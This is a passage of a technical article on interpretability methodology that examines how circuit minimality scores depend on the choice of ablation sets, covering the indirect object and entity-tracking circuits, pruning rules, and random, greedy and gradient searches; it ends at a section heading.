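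Wang and colleagues cite their minimality scores when they write that the backups have less individual importance than the other heads. That is true of most backups, but 11.2 scores higher than all three name movers. The comparison is also weak because K differs for every head in the chain. Averaging each head's effect over many orders would at least treat the heads alike, but it wouldn't test whether some K gives a high score.

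### Effects with an unexpected sign

Removing head 9.6 raised F from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head passes with a score of 5.6%. That is slightly above the 5.3% of S-inhibition head 7.3, but removing head 7.3 lowers F. A chart of absolute scores doesn't show that the two effects have opposite signs.

The result is odd because other evidence indicates that 9.6 helps. Wang and colleagues classed it as a name mover partly because the logit difference fell sharply when they replaced only what the head sends directly to the output. They also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head would raise most.

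Self-repair could account for the difference. An effect of −0.20 would then mean that later heads' reactions to the removal exceeded the direct contribution of 9.6 by 0.20. If 9.6 had been contributing 0.50, for example, the rest of the circuit would have gained 0.70 when it was removed. Some heads could plausibly react this way, since all the backups were still in the circuit and six of them are in layers 10 and 11, where they and both negative heads can read what 9.6 writes. Rushing and Nanda saw such overcompensation on individual tokens, but here it would have to occur on average over the whole task.

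If later heads do overcompensate for 9.6, its effect should become positive when K also contains the negative heads and the backups in layers 10 and 11. The table has no such K, and in its only test of 9.6, the head makes the circuit worse.

Head 11.2 has the reverse problem. Wang and colleagues found that before the name movers are removed, it attends more to the first "John" than to "Mary" and mainly writes "John", the wrong answer. Removing it should therefore raise the logit difference, yet removing it in the chain lowered F by 0.42. Perhaps it behaves differently once so many other heads are missing, just as negative head 10.7 starts to help once the name movers are gone. If so, its high score reflects a role it plays only in a heavily damaged circuit.

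In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), researchers removed edges from this circuit one after another, starting with those that had the lowest minimality scores. Here too, performance changed in unexpected ways: faithfulness did not move steadily in one direction, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative heads. They could also remove about 20% of the edges. This doesn't contradict the table, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not, but it means the circuit has superfluous parts even though 26 heads pass.

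### The 1% mark

Backups 9.0 and 11.9 have the lowest scores. Removing either lowers F from 0.45 to 0.41. This drop of 0.04 is about 1.1% of F(M), just over the 1% that Wang and colleagues count as non-trivial.

The margin is smaller than the rounding error. A value printed as 0.45 could be between 0.445 and 0.455, and one printed as 0.41 between 0.405 and 0.415, so the true drop is between 0.03 and 0.05, or 0.8% to 1.4% of F(M). Wang and colleagues presumably had the unrounded values, so the two heads may well pass, but we can't confirm that from the table alone. The drop also has some sampling error, because both values of F are averages over sampled prompts, and the table has no error bars. Much of that error would cancel if they used the same prompts for both values, but a difference of 0.04 should still be reported with a measured uncertainty.

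The set K is unclear too. For both 9.0 and 11.9, the appendix gives K ∪ {v} as all name movers and negative heads. If that means only the three name movers, the two negative heads and v, ablating the negative heads must have lowered F from 2.11 to 0.45. That seems unlikely, since removing them from the whole circuit raises F by 1.45. The numbers fit better if "all name movers" includes the backups. K ∪ {v} would then contain 13 heads, half the circuit, and would be the same set for both heads. That would also explain why both rows end at exactly 0.41.

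On this reading, 9.0 and 11.9 contribute almost nothing even when each is the last head of its kind. That is unsurprising for 11.9, one of the two backups that copy both names equally. But the other, 10.2, scored 4.5%, while 9.0, which behaves much like a name mover, scored only 1.1%. The scores for 9.0 and 11.9 may be low because K had already damaged the circuit too much for any head to make a large difference, or because these two heads do very little. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backup heads doesn't significantly change the circuit's behaviour, which favours the second explanation.

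How many heads pass depends heavily on the threshold, and on whether the analyst uses signed effects:

| Threshold (share of F(M)) | Heads that pass, absolute score | Heads that pass, signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 | 23 |
| 2% | 24 | 21 |
| 5% | 21 | 18 |
| 10% | 15 | 13 |

A threshold of 2% would match the cut-off that Wang and colleagues used to select the backup heads, and it would exclude heads 9.0 and 11.9. At 5%, three more backups would fail, but every head that isn't a backup would still pass on its absolute score. The paper doesn't justify choosing 1% over these alternatives, and the figure looks more like a description of the lowest scores than a standard set in advance.

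### The missing 0.48

The table gives a starting value of 2.62 for the whole circuit, but the main text implies 3.10. With the table's value, the circuit keeps 74% of the model's performance rather than the reported 87%.

Both the PDF and HTML editions contain both numbers, and neither explains the difference. The circuit changed between versions of the paper. In the abstracts on two conference websites, Wang and colleagues describe 28 heads rather than 26. One of the two figures could therefore be left over from an earlier circuit, but the table lists exactly 26 heads and doesn't show when the 2.62 was calculated. The code release, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, has separate notebooks for minimality and completeness, so the tests may come from separate runs. Its documentation doesn't mention the discrepancy.

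The F(C) value of 2.62 looks like a real measurement from a different run, and a simple misprint is unlikely. If F(C) were 3.10 and the rest of the table were right, removing 9.9 would lower F by 0.84 and removing 10.0 by only 0.35. Removing 11.10 would raise F by 0.03 on its own but by 0.80 after 10.7 had been removed. Such uneven steps are possible, but 2.62 makes them more even in both cases.

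Different test prompts probably don't explain the gap either. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 in one of the paper's experiments and 3.55 in others, so it hardly varies between samples. The ablation is a more likely cause, because it affects the circuit's score but not the full model's.

The circuit's score depends on how many prompts researchers average to calculate the replacement values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the original experiments used around seven prompts per template. A summary posted under the same title reports that the score rises with this number, and that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. The proposed reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers, while an average over many prompts only removes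 the information.

The summary also describes an apparent oversight in the released code, which divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates. A request for 100 prompts with 15 templates would produce six or seven per template. The original experiments used different code, but the oversight may have been copied from there. If the minimality run requested fewer prompts than the faithfulness run, its averages would have been noisier and its F lower, perhaps by enough to explain the drop from 3.10 to 2.62. Rerunning the test with different numbers of prompts would check this guess.

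Other details of the set-up also change F(C). The circuit does better on prompts where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary…") than on those where it comes second. Cutting edges instead of ablating heads raises the circuit's score to nearly 150% of the full model's, averaged over individual prompts. Because of this variation, a table of minimality scores needs to include the F(C) from its own run.

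How much does the 0.48 matter? If the whole table comes from one run, its scores are at least consistent with one another, and repeated entries such as 0.24, 0.60 and 4.07 suggest that it does. The trouble starts when someone uses the table to ask whether conditioning was necessary, because that requires F(C). For five heads, the table contains the value of F after removing that head alone:

| Head | F without it | Effect alone if F(C) = 2.62 | Effect alone if F(C) = 3.10 | Effect given the other head in its class |
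|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 0.84 | not given |
| 4.11 | 1.75 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 | −0.65 | −0.17 | −0.94 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 | −0.51 | −0.03 | −0.80 |

If F(C) is 2.62, all five heads pass the 1% mark without any conditioning. If it is 3.10, head 11.10 has an effect of only 0.03, or 0.8% of F(M), and fails unless 10.7 is removed first. Among the previous token heads, removing 2.2 first makes 4.11 look slightly more important if F(C) is 2.62 but much less important if it is 3.10.

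The overlap between duplicate token heads doesn't depend on the choice. With 3.10, restoring all three would add 2.50, less than the 2.81 they add separately. The overlap between the negative heads becomes larger. But we can't tell from the published numbers whether either previous token head partly substitutes for the other.

### How far to trust sets chosen by hand

Choosing K by hand produces results that people can interpret. For example, "When the other duplicate token heads are gone, 0.1 accounts for 1.30 logits" is a claim about a mechanism, and someone who doubts it knows what to check. The method also needs few runs, and an analyst who tries one or two sets per head is much less likely to find a high score by chance than one who searches through thousands.

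That advantage disappears if the analyst tries many sets and reports the best. Wang and colleagues started with the rest of the class and made "a more careful choice" where this did not work well. The appendix lists the sets they chose, but not the rejected sets or their scores. The two fuzzy induction heads got their own K, as did 9.0 and 11.9. Choosing K this way does not invalidate a pass, but it makes a pass close to the threshold less convincing. The two heads closest to the threshold are among those for which the rule changed.

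Testing every head with the same few sets would have avoided much of this. The paper's choices amount to three basic rules: removing the rest of the class, the negative heads, or the heads earlier in a chain. Applying all three to each of the 26 heads would have taken at most 78 pairs of runs. It would have shown what head 5.9 scores without the other induction heads, and whether head 9.6 ever helps.

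Gong and colleagues came closer to this in their search for backups. They also relied on prior knowledge by taking the three name movers as given, but they used the same K for every candidate head, so their ranking reflects differences between heads rather than between sets. But a single K can reveal only the heads that respond to that removal. Their benchmark also counts all eight of the original backups as correct, including 9.0 and 11.9.

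The knowledge used to choose the sets is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues selected the backup heads for their direct effects after removing the name movers, then tested most of them with the name movers in K. Because this test partly repeats the selection, a pass is weaker evidence for these heads than for a head chosen on other grounds. A pass still wasn't guaranteed, since the selection measured direct effects in the full model and the test measured total effects in the isolated circuit.

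Choosing sets by role can also miss the most revealing cases. When Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing whole classes of heads, their circuit looked good. A greedy search then found sets, mostly mixtures of several classes, for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits. In a minimality test, missing the best K can only make a head's score too low, so hand-picked sets are less reliable for rejecting a head than for passing it.

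The method also requires already knowing what the heads do. Wang and colleagues could assign each of their 26 heads to a class because they had traced the circuit back from the output and studied where the heads attend. A circuit found by automated search may have hundreds of components and no classes, leaving the analyst with no obvious set to remove.

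## Choosing K by ranking: pruning the entity tracking circuit

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues had a draft circuit of 90 heads, 50 of them in a single group. With so many heads to test, they used a ranking to choose K for each one. They also used the test to shrink the draft, deleting every head that failed, whereas Wang and colleagues had used it to check that a finished circuit held nothing superfluous.

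### The task and the draft circuit

The circuit performs entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and then asks about one of them, as in "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The description names the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't find the answer by looking for the longest matching stretch of text and copying the next word. Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, gets 66% of these prompts right, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven objects at random.

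To draft the circuit, the researchers used path patching. This method replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on a different prompt, then measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Working backwards from the output, they found four groups of heads:

- Group A, at the last token, attends to the correct object and copies it to the output.
- Group B, also at the last token, passes the object's position in the list to group A.
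- Group C, at the box label in the question, supplies that position to group B.
- Group D, at the earlier mention of the same label, gathers information about that part of the description for group C.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include, so the researchers chose the group sizes in the draft circuit (50, 10, 25 and 5). They suspected that some of these heads were redundant.

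Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since found the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*). When a later instruction puts a new object into a box, that model uses mostly different heads in groups C and D. A circuit pruned on one kind of sentence may therefore lack heads that another kind needs.

### The ranking

For each head v in the draft circuit C, the procedure has four steps:

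1. For every other head w in v's group, calculate F(C \ {w}) − F(C \ {v, w}).
2. Rank these heads from the largest difference to the smallest, and take up to the top 30% as K.
3. Calculate v's relative contribution: (F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))) / F(C \ (K ∪ {v})).
4. Drop v if the result is below 1%.

Here F is accuracy over 500 prompts, with mean ablation of every head outside the circuit.

The difference in step 1 is the effect of v given K = {w}. By the identity given earlier, it equals v's effect alone plus the interaction between v and w. Since v's effect alone is the same for every w, the ranking orders heads by how strongly they interact with v and puts v's most likely substitutes first. The analyst needs to know which group each head belongs to, but not what each head does.

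A group of n heads has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and one ablation of a pair serves the rankings of both its members. The draft therefore needs

1,225 + 45 + 300 + 10 = 1,580 pair ablations

plus 90 single ablations. At 500 prompts each, that is about 835,000 runs of the model on short prompts. Ranking every head against the whole circuit would have taken 4,005 pairs. By staying within groups, Prakash and colleagues saved more than half of that, but they gave up sets like the one Wang and colleagues used for the fuzzy induction heads, where K came from a different class.

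Prakash and colleagues call their approach greedy, but they rank heads only once, using pairs, so the ranking misses any effect that appears only when three or more heads are removed. A greedy search usually removes one head, re-evaluates all the others and repeats, like the pruning loop in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025).

Suppose a group has ten heads. Any one of v, w and x is enough for full performance, and the other seven do nothing. Removing any two heads leaves F at 1, so every difference in v's ranking is zero. The 30% limit allows K to contain two of the other nine heads, and only K = {w, x} would show that v matters. An analyst who breaks the ties at random has a 1 in 36 chance of choosing that pair.

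The phrase "up to" also leaves the size of K unspecified. In group A, K could contain anywhere from one to 14 heads. If the researchers tried several sizes and kept the best score, each head had several chances to pass. If they always used the maximum, they were more likely to damage the circuit too much for the test to work.

### The floor effect

Wang and colleagues usually chose K to be the rest of v's class, but that choice was unsuitable here. Prakash and colleagues explain that removing nearly all of a large group lowers performance so much that a single remaining head can't restore it. They give no scores for K chosen this way, but they did remove each whole group from the finished circuit. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.0 without group A, to 0.02 without group B or without group C, and to 0.46 without group D.

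These figures show how severe the floor effect would have been. If a single head of group A can't produce correct answers alone, F(C \ K) is already about zero when K is the rest of the group, and removing that head can't lower it further. Every head in group A would then fail the test and be deleted, although together they account for all of the circuit's accuracy.

Measuring accuracy makes the floor effect worse, because accuracy doesn't change when a head on its own raises the logit of "apple" without making it the top answer. The floor therefore depends partly on the metric, and an analyst who suspects a floor effect can repeat the test with a more sensitive metric before deleting anything.

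Taking at most 30% of the group reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the amount of damage a model can tolerate varies. In experiments reported in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy first rose slightly and then collapsed when the heads with the largest estimated influence on a task were zeroed. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the collapse came after zeroing 200 heads with positive influence on one task and 400 on another. Zeroing random heads produced a gradual decline instead. The heads at the top of Prakash and colleagues' ranking are not random either, because they are selected for their joint effect with v.

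The paper's completeness check gives another reason for caution. Removing random subsets from the pruned circuit reduced its average accuracy to 0.0, while removing the same subsets from the full model left an accuracy of 0.11. The paper doesn't give the sizes of these subsets, so we can't compare them with the sets K used for pruning. It also doesn't give F(C \ K) for any head, so a reader can't tell a useless head from one tested when accuracy was already too low to fall further.

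### The effect of the denominator

Wang and colleagues divide every effect by the same number, F(M). Prakash and colleagues divide by the performance that remains after removing both K and v, so their pass mark amounts to

F(C \ K) ≥ 1.01 × F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))

The more damage K does, the smaller the absolute effect v needs. Head 9.0 of the indirect object circuit, which scored 1.1% on the original scale, illustrates this:

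(0.45 − 0.41) / 0.41 = 0.098, or about 10%

The effect is still 0.04 logits and looks nine times as large only because the denominator has shrunk from 3.56 to 0.41. Allowing for rounding in the published values, the result is between 7% and 12%, so a head that barely reached the original threshold now passes easily.

S-inhibition head 7.3 now scores 79% and fuzzy induction head 5.9 scores 22%, the reverse of their original order. The order changes mainly because removing K left much less of the circuit working when 7.3 was tested. All 23 heads whose removal lowers F would score at least 6% on this scale, so a 1% cutoff would remove none of them with the published sets K.

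It would remove the other three. Prakash and colleagues keep the sign of the effect and count only positive contributions, so name mover 9.6, whose ablation raised F, fails:

(1.91 − 2.11) / 2.11 = −0.095, or about −9%

The two negative heads also fail, at −23% and −20%. Deleting them would leave a circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, so a signed rule is better suited to finding helpful heads than to fully explaining the model's behaviour.

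These calculations only illustrate the scoring rule. Prakash and colleagues' ranking might choose different sets K for the indirect object heads, and their rule was designed for accuracy, which can't be negative, whereas a logit difference can be. If removing v lowered the logit difference from 0.2 to −0.1, v would have contributed 0.3, but its relative score would be −300% and it would fail.

Accuracy has its own problem because it changes in steps. With 500 prompts, each correct answer adds 0.002. If the circuit still gets 330 prompts right without K and v, v must add four correct answers to reach 1%. If the circuit gets only 100 right, one more is enough. At 10 right, one more scores 10%, and at zero the score is undefined. When the circuit gets few prompts right, a single prompt can therefore determine whether a head is kept.

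*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) notes the same difficulty with ratios. It compares the joint effect of removing attention heads and neurons from medical language models with the sum of their separate effects. It reports the ratio of the interaction to that sum but calls the ratio unstable, and bases its conclusion on the undivided interaction. An analyst using Prakash and colleagues' score could likewise report the raw effect beside it and require v to pass on both.

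### What the pruning removed

The researchers also built circuits for Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B further trained on arithmetic. The table gives the number of heads before and after pruning.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 40 | 80 → 68 | 80 → 68 |
| B | 10 → 7 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 29 |
| C | 25 → 20 | 50 → 40 | 50 → 40 |
| D | 5 → 5 | 40 → 39 | 40 → 38 |
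| Total | 90 → 72 | 200 → 175 | 200 → 175 |

The pruned Llama-7B circuit has an accuracy of 0.66, the same as the full model. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position score 0.00. The pruned Goat-7B circuit scores 0.81 and the FLoat-7B circuit 0.82, against 0.82 for each full model. All three circuits are therefore still faithful after pruning.

It is harder to tell whether pruning lowered accuracy, because the paper doesn't report the 90-head draft's accuracy. The draft could have scored above 0.66, like the 175-head Goat-7B circuit, which scores 0.77 when run in Llama-7B. Prakash and colleagues suspect that circuit scores higher because it leaves out negative heads.

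The results also don't show that these were the right 18 heads to remove. In such a large draft, deleting ten random heads from group A, three from B and five from C might have done equally little harm. Running that comparison several times would show whether the ranking and the 1% cut work better than random choice. The random circuits in the paper don't provide this comparison, because they replace the entire circuit.

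Prakash and colleagues take the difference between 72 and 175 heads as a sign that training on arithmetic added components to the circuit. Most of that difference existed before the test, since they started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for the other models, and pruning removed only 20% and 12.5%. The Llama-7B circuit could not have ended up with more than 90 heads, but the model's accuracy with the Goat-7B circuit's heads suggests that a larger draft might have kept many more. Comparing sizes after pruning would have required drafts of equal size.

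Later work also relies on the list of heads kept after pruning. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes among its tasks the Llama-7B circuit, with its heads grouped by role. A head that the pruning removed by mistake would be missing from such a reference list.

### Deleting heads together

In each test, the analyst removes K and one head v and keeps the rest of the draft. Pruning simultaneously removes every head that failed, leaving a circuit that none of the tests examined. Small losses add up even if the heads don't interact. If deleting each of 18 heads reduced performance by just under 1% on the relative scale, deleting all of them would reduce it by about 16%.

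Interactions can make the loss much larger. In the example with three interchangeable heads, v, w and x would probably all fail, and deleting all three would reduce F from 1 to 0.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example with four heads in the first layer of a transformer. The intact model had an accuracy of 0.843 on the test task. Accuracy fell to between 0.596 and 0.831 when the heads were zeroed one at a time, and to 0.151 when all four were zeroed together. The joint drop in accuracy was 1.9 times the sum of the separate drops. As a control, zeroing four other heads from the same layer together caused no drop.

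*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) applies Prakash and colleagues' rule more aggressively, to prune a whole circuit. It uses the same relative score and 1% cut on prompts that describe three boxes and then swap the contents of two. For each of four models, Oh and Demberg started with 145 heads in five groups. The margin in the table is how far, on average, the correct object's logit exceeds those of the other candidates.

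| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, pruned circuit | Margin, full model | Margin, pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 38 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma-12B | 83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama-3B | 42 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama-8B | 40 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

Oh and Demberg measured accuracy on 300 prompts not used to find the circuits, so these figures are more trustworthy than a retest on the same prompts. In Gemma-9B, the pruned circuit keeps 89% of the accuracy but less than a third of the margin, so accuracy alone understates how much has changed. The loss could come from the pruning or from heads the draft already lacked. Oh and Demberg don't report the drafts' accuracy or how they chose K, and they acknowledge that their circuits may omit backup components.

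In Gemma-9B and Llama-3B, the pruning deleted all ten heads of one group, which was thought to carry information about which box is which. Oh and Demberg suggest that the residual stream may already hold this information by the time the model needs it. But if the ten heads can all stand in for one another, each would also fail the pruning test if K were too small. Restoring the entire group and measuring accuracy again would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should rise if the heads were useful but interchangeable.

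Pruning in stages makes such losses easier to catch. The routine in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) ablates the 20% of heads with the lowest scores, recalculates the scores for those that remain, and repeats. It stops when the loss more than doubles or accuracy drops by more than 10%, and it returns the last circuit within those limits. Because the scores are recalculated after each cut, a backup head's score can rise once the heads it backs up are gone, before the next cut is made.

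*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tests every cut on prompts kept separate from those used for ranking. The procedure first tries to remove 30% of the remaining edges. If accuracy falls more than five percentage points below that of the full model, or general language ability suffers, it restores the previous circuit and tries a cut half the size, down to a minimum of 5%. Senthil Kumar found that performance could stay stable for many rounds and then collapse after one cut, so a single check at the end may come too late to identify the cause. The method also retrains the model between cuts, so its very small circuits don't show how far one can prune an unchanged model, but the checks don't depend on retraining.

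A retest should also measure completeness, because pruning can remove backups without affecting accuracy in the intact circuit. When Prakash and colleagues removed the 40 group A heads left after pruning, accuracy was 0.19 in the full model and 0.0 in the pruned circuit. They suspect that the circuit lacks some heads, possibly backups. The ten heads they had pruned from group A are obvious candidates because they were still active in the full model. Adding those ten back to the circuit and repeating the removal would show how much of the 0.19 comes from them.

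## Searching for K: random, greedy and gradient methods, and the noise they add

Choosing K by hand requires knowing what each head does, and ranking heads in pairs misses any backup that appears only after three or more heads are removed. An automated search can avoid both problems, but there are usually far too many sets to try them all, and the best score among many tries is partly due to luck.

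### How many sets there are

Each head of a 26-head circuit has 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible sets K. Every score compares two subcircuits, but the same subcircuit can be used in the scores of many heads. Running each of the circuit's 2^26 = 67,108,864 subcircuits once is enough to compute all 872 million scores for the 26 heads.

The table below shows how long this would take for circuits of different sizes, assuming each subcircuit needs 100 prompts and a computer processes 10,000 prompts a second.

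| Components in the circuit | Subcircuits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 82 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
| 26 (indirect object circuit) | 67,108,864 | 7.8 days |
| 72 (pruned entity tracking circuit) | 4.7 × 10^21 | 1.5 trillion years |

On these assumptions, an exhaustive search of Wang and colleagues' circuit would take a lot of compute but be possible, although they called it intractable. Each additional component doubles the compute needed, so the practical limit is somewhere in the twenties of components. Senthil Kumar set the limit for exhaustive tests lower, at 13 edges.

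Limiting the size of K helps enormously. To score every head with every K of up to three heads, an analyst only needs the subcircuits with at most four heads missing:

1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 + 14,950 = 17,902

At the speed assumed above, that takes three minutes. For the 72-head circuit, the same search means testing about 1.1 million subcircuits, which is still feasible. This search seems the obvious place to start, since it will find any useful K of three heads or fewer, whatever roles those heads have.

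### Random sampling

For larger sets, the simplest method is to add each of the other heads to K independently with probability 1/2. This needs no theory of the circuit, but it often misses the sets that matter.

Suppose that v has three backups, any one of which can do its job. K then reveals v only if it contains all three. K must also leave out every head whose loss would break the circuit regardless of v. If there are m such essential heads, the chance that a random K is useful is

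(1/2)^(3 + m)

| Essential heads (m) | Chance for one set | Chance that 10 sets include a useful one | Chance that 1,000 sets do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 256 | 3.8% | 98% |
| 10 | 1 in 8,192 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 22 | 1 in 33.5 million | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

In the last row, all the other heads are essential, so only one of the 33.5 million sets works.

Coin tossing does badly because it removes 12 or 13 heads on average, half the circuit. In the indirect object circuit, removing just the four S-inhibition heads lowers F to 0.24, so many random sets would leave little performance for v to affect. Sampling smaller sets works much better. If K has exactly three heads, one of 2,300 possible sets is right, however many of the other heads are essential. An analyst who doesn't know how many backups to expect can first draw a size for K, say between one and eight,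 and then draw that many heads.

Wang and colleagues used coin-toss sampling to test completeness. The circuit and the full model stayed close on ten random sets and on whole classes of heads. Only their greedy search found sets on which the two diverged.

### Greedy search

A greedy search builds K one head at a time. Wang and colleagues print theirs as a short algorithm:

1. Start with K empty.
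2. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, N.
3. Draw k heads at random from those still in the circuit.
4. For each drawn head v, calculate |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|, and find the head with the largest value.
5. Add that head to K.

The algorithm returns K after N rounds. Wang and colleagues set k to 10 for the 26-head circuit but don't give N. Runs differ because each round draws only some of the heads. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from intermediate rounds.

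The text and the algorithm disagree about what the search maximises. According to the text, it is the incompleteness score, so step 4 should compare the circuit with the full model M:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(M \ (K ∪ {v}))|

The step as printed calculates the minimality score of v given K, so it picks the head whose removal changes the circuit most. It doesn't run M. A head that matters equally to the circuit and the model would therefore score well, even though removing it wouldn't make the two any less alike. The line may be a misprint. If the search did run as printed, only the final choice of five sets favoured incompleteness.

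Wang and colleagues list four of the sets they found:

| K | Classes it draws on |
|---|---|
| 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5, 2.2 | name mover, induction, previous token |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | name mover, negative, S-inhibition, induction, previous token |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | negative, induction, previous token |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | name mover, negative, backup, duplicate token, induction, previous token |

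The greedy sets gave incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of F(M). Scores were similarly high for the simpler circuit without backup or negative heads. The hardest test therefore didn't distinguish the two circuits, although the simpler one had done clearly worse on random sets and whole classes.

Wang and colleagues found the sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from different classes. All four sets contain at least one induction head and one previous token head, and the induction heads depend on the previous token heads. Perhaps the full model has another route for the position signal, which the circuit lacks. But heads from both classes have large effects, so the printed rule would often pick them even if no such route exists.

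To look for a K that reveals one particular head v, an analyst can change the objective and keep v fixed:

1. Start with K empty and record v's minimality score.
2. For every other head w still in the circuit, calculate v's score given K ∪ {w}.
3. Add the w that gives the highest score, even if that score is lower than the previous one.
4. Stop when K reaches a size limit or F(C \ K) falls too low for v to make a difference.
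5. Return the K with the highest score from any round.

Five rounds for one head of a 26-head circuit involve 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115 candidate sets. Each set requires evaluating two subcircuits, so testing all 26 heads takes about 6,000 evaluations.

This search works well when redundancy is partial, because removing the first backup already raises v's score a little, but it works badly when redundancy is complete. In the example with three perfect backups, v scores zero until all three are removed, so the first two rounds end in ties. If the search breaks ties at random, it has a 3/25 × 2/24, or 1 in 100, chance of picking a backup in both rounds. If all the other heads are essential, any other pick breaks the circuit and the search fails.

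Beam search carries several partial sets forward instead of one, so it is less likely to get stuck than greedy search. *ApproxBrain* (2026) uses it to find which neurons suffice in networks modelled on the wiring of real nervous systems. The method is meant for cases where damage depends on interactions between neurons and doesn't always grow as more neurons are removed. Damage doesn't always grow in the indirect object circuit either, since removing its negative heads raises F. So when a set K fails to reveal v, an analyst can't assume that every larger set containing K will also fail.

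*ApproxBrain* also searches whole groups of neurons before single ones. According to the paper, this can permanently exclude a circuit spread over many groups. As a control, *ApproxBrain* shuffles the group labels at random, which separates the benefit of using groups at all from the benefit of using the right ones. The same control would suit a search for K that starts with classes of heads.

Another precaution is to run the search several times. *LAWFUL* (2026) builds circuits greedily, then prunes each one in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. Even so, the method guarantees only that no single component added since the last pruning can still be removed. A smaller circuit may exist. Similarly, a greedy search that finds no useful K doesn't show that none exists.

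### Gradient search

Greedy search tests candidates one by one. A gradient search adjusts all of them at once by giving each component a mask between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves it intact, 0 ablates it and values in between mix the two. If m stands for the masks on all the heads except v, the quantity to maximise is

S(m) = F(m, v intact) − F(m, v ablated)

The gradient of S shows how a small change in each mask would alter v's effect. The analyst repeatedly moves every mask a little in the direction that raises S. At the end, the heads with masks near 0 form K. The analyst must then score K with full ablations, because a head at 30% strength isn't ablated and rounding its mask can change the result. The analyst can also look for negative effects by running a second search that minimises S.

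The starting point matters. Take an idealised circuit with one essential head u and three backups w, x and y, each of which can replace v. If the letters also stand for the masks, v's effect is

u(1 − w)(1 − x)(1 − y)

In the intact circuit every mask is 1, and slightly changing any one of them doesn't affect the result. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search gets stuck as the greedy search did. With every mask at 0.5, the gradient is 0.125 for u and −0.125 for each backup, so the search strengthens u, weakens the backups and finds K = {w, x, y}. But if there were 22 essential heads instead of one, v's effect at these settings would be only 0.5^25, or about 0.00000003, and the gradient would be too small to detect above the noise.

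Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a gradient search over masks for a different purpose. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 end up in use. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, from g = 0 to g = 1. The piece's mask is

m = g + (1 − g)r

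where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact. A piece with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, along with any other unimportant pieces.

No one can try every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample r in two ways. One is to draw it at random. The other is adversarial: gradient ascent looks for the values of r that change the model's output most, and the procedure clips r to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They warn that random sampling can greatly underestimate the worst case. Under adversarial masks, the KL divergence between the altered and the original output grew with the number of steps:

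| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A tester who stopped at 20 steps would think the pieces much safer to remove than one who continued to 320. The result of any search over sets similarly depends on how long it runs, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the search.

Adversarial masks test whether components judged unimportant can be removed in any combination, and a single harmful combination counts against the decomposition. A conditional test removes components that are supposed to be important, and v passes if removing at least one combination of them reveals that v is needed. Adversarial masks are therefore closer to a completeness test than to a search for K, although the same optimiser could be used for either.

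Bushnaq and colleagues' reason for testing combinations also applies to circuits. Two components may cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone has an effect but removing both has none. A test that only removed both together would wrongly suggest that they are unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues also had to stop the search from exploiting noise. Many inactive parts of a network each have a small random influence on the output, and these influences normally cancel. On a given input, an unrestricted search can remove the parts that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way, so the remaining influences add up to a large change in the output. For their evaluations, they therefore make the search use the same r for every text in a batch of 128. A search for K already has this kind of restriction because K is the same for all prompts, but it can still overfit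 the prompts used.

### How a search turns noise into a pass

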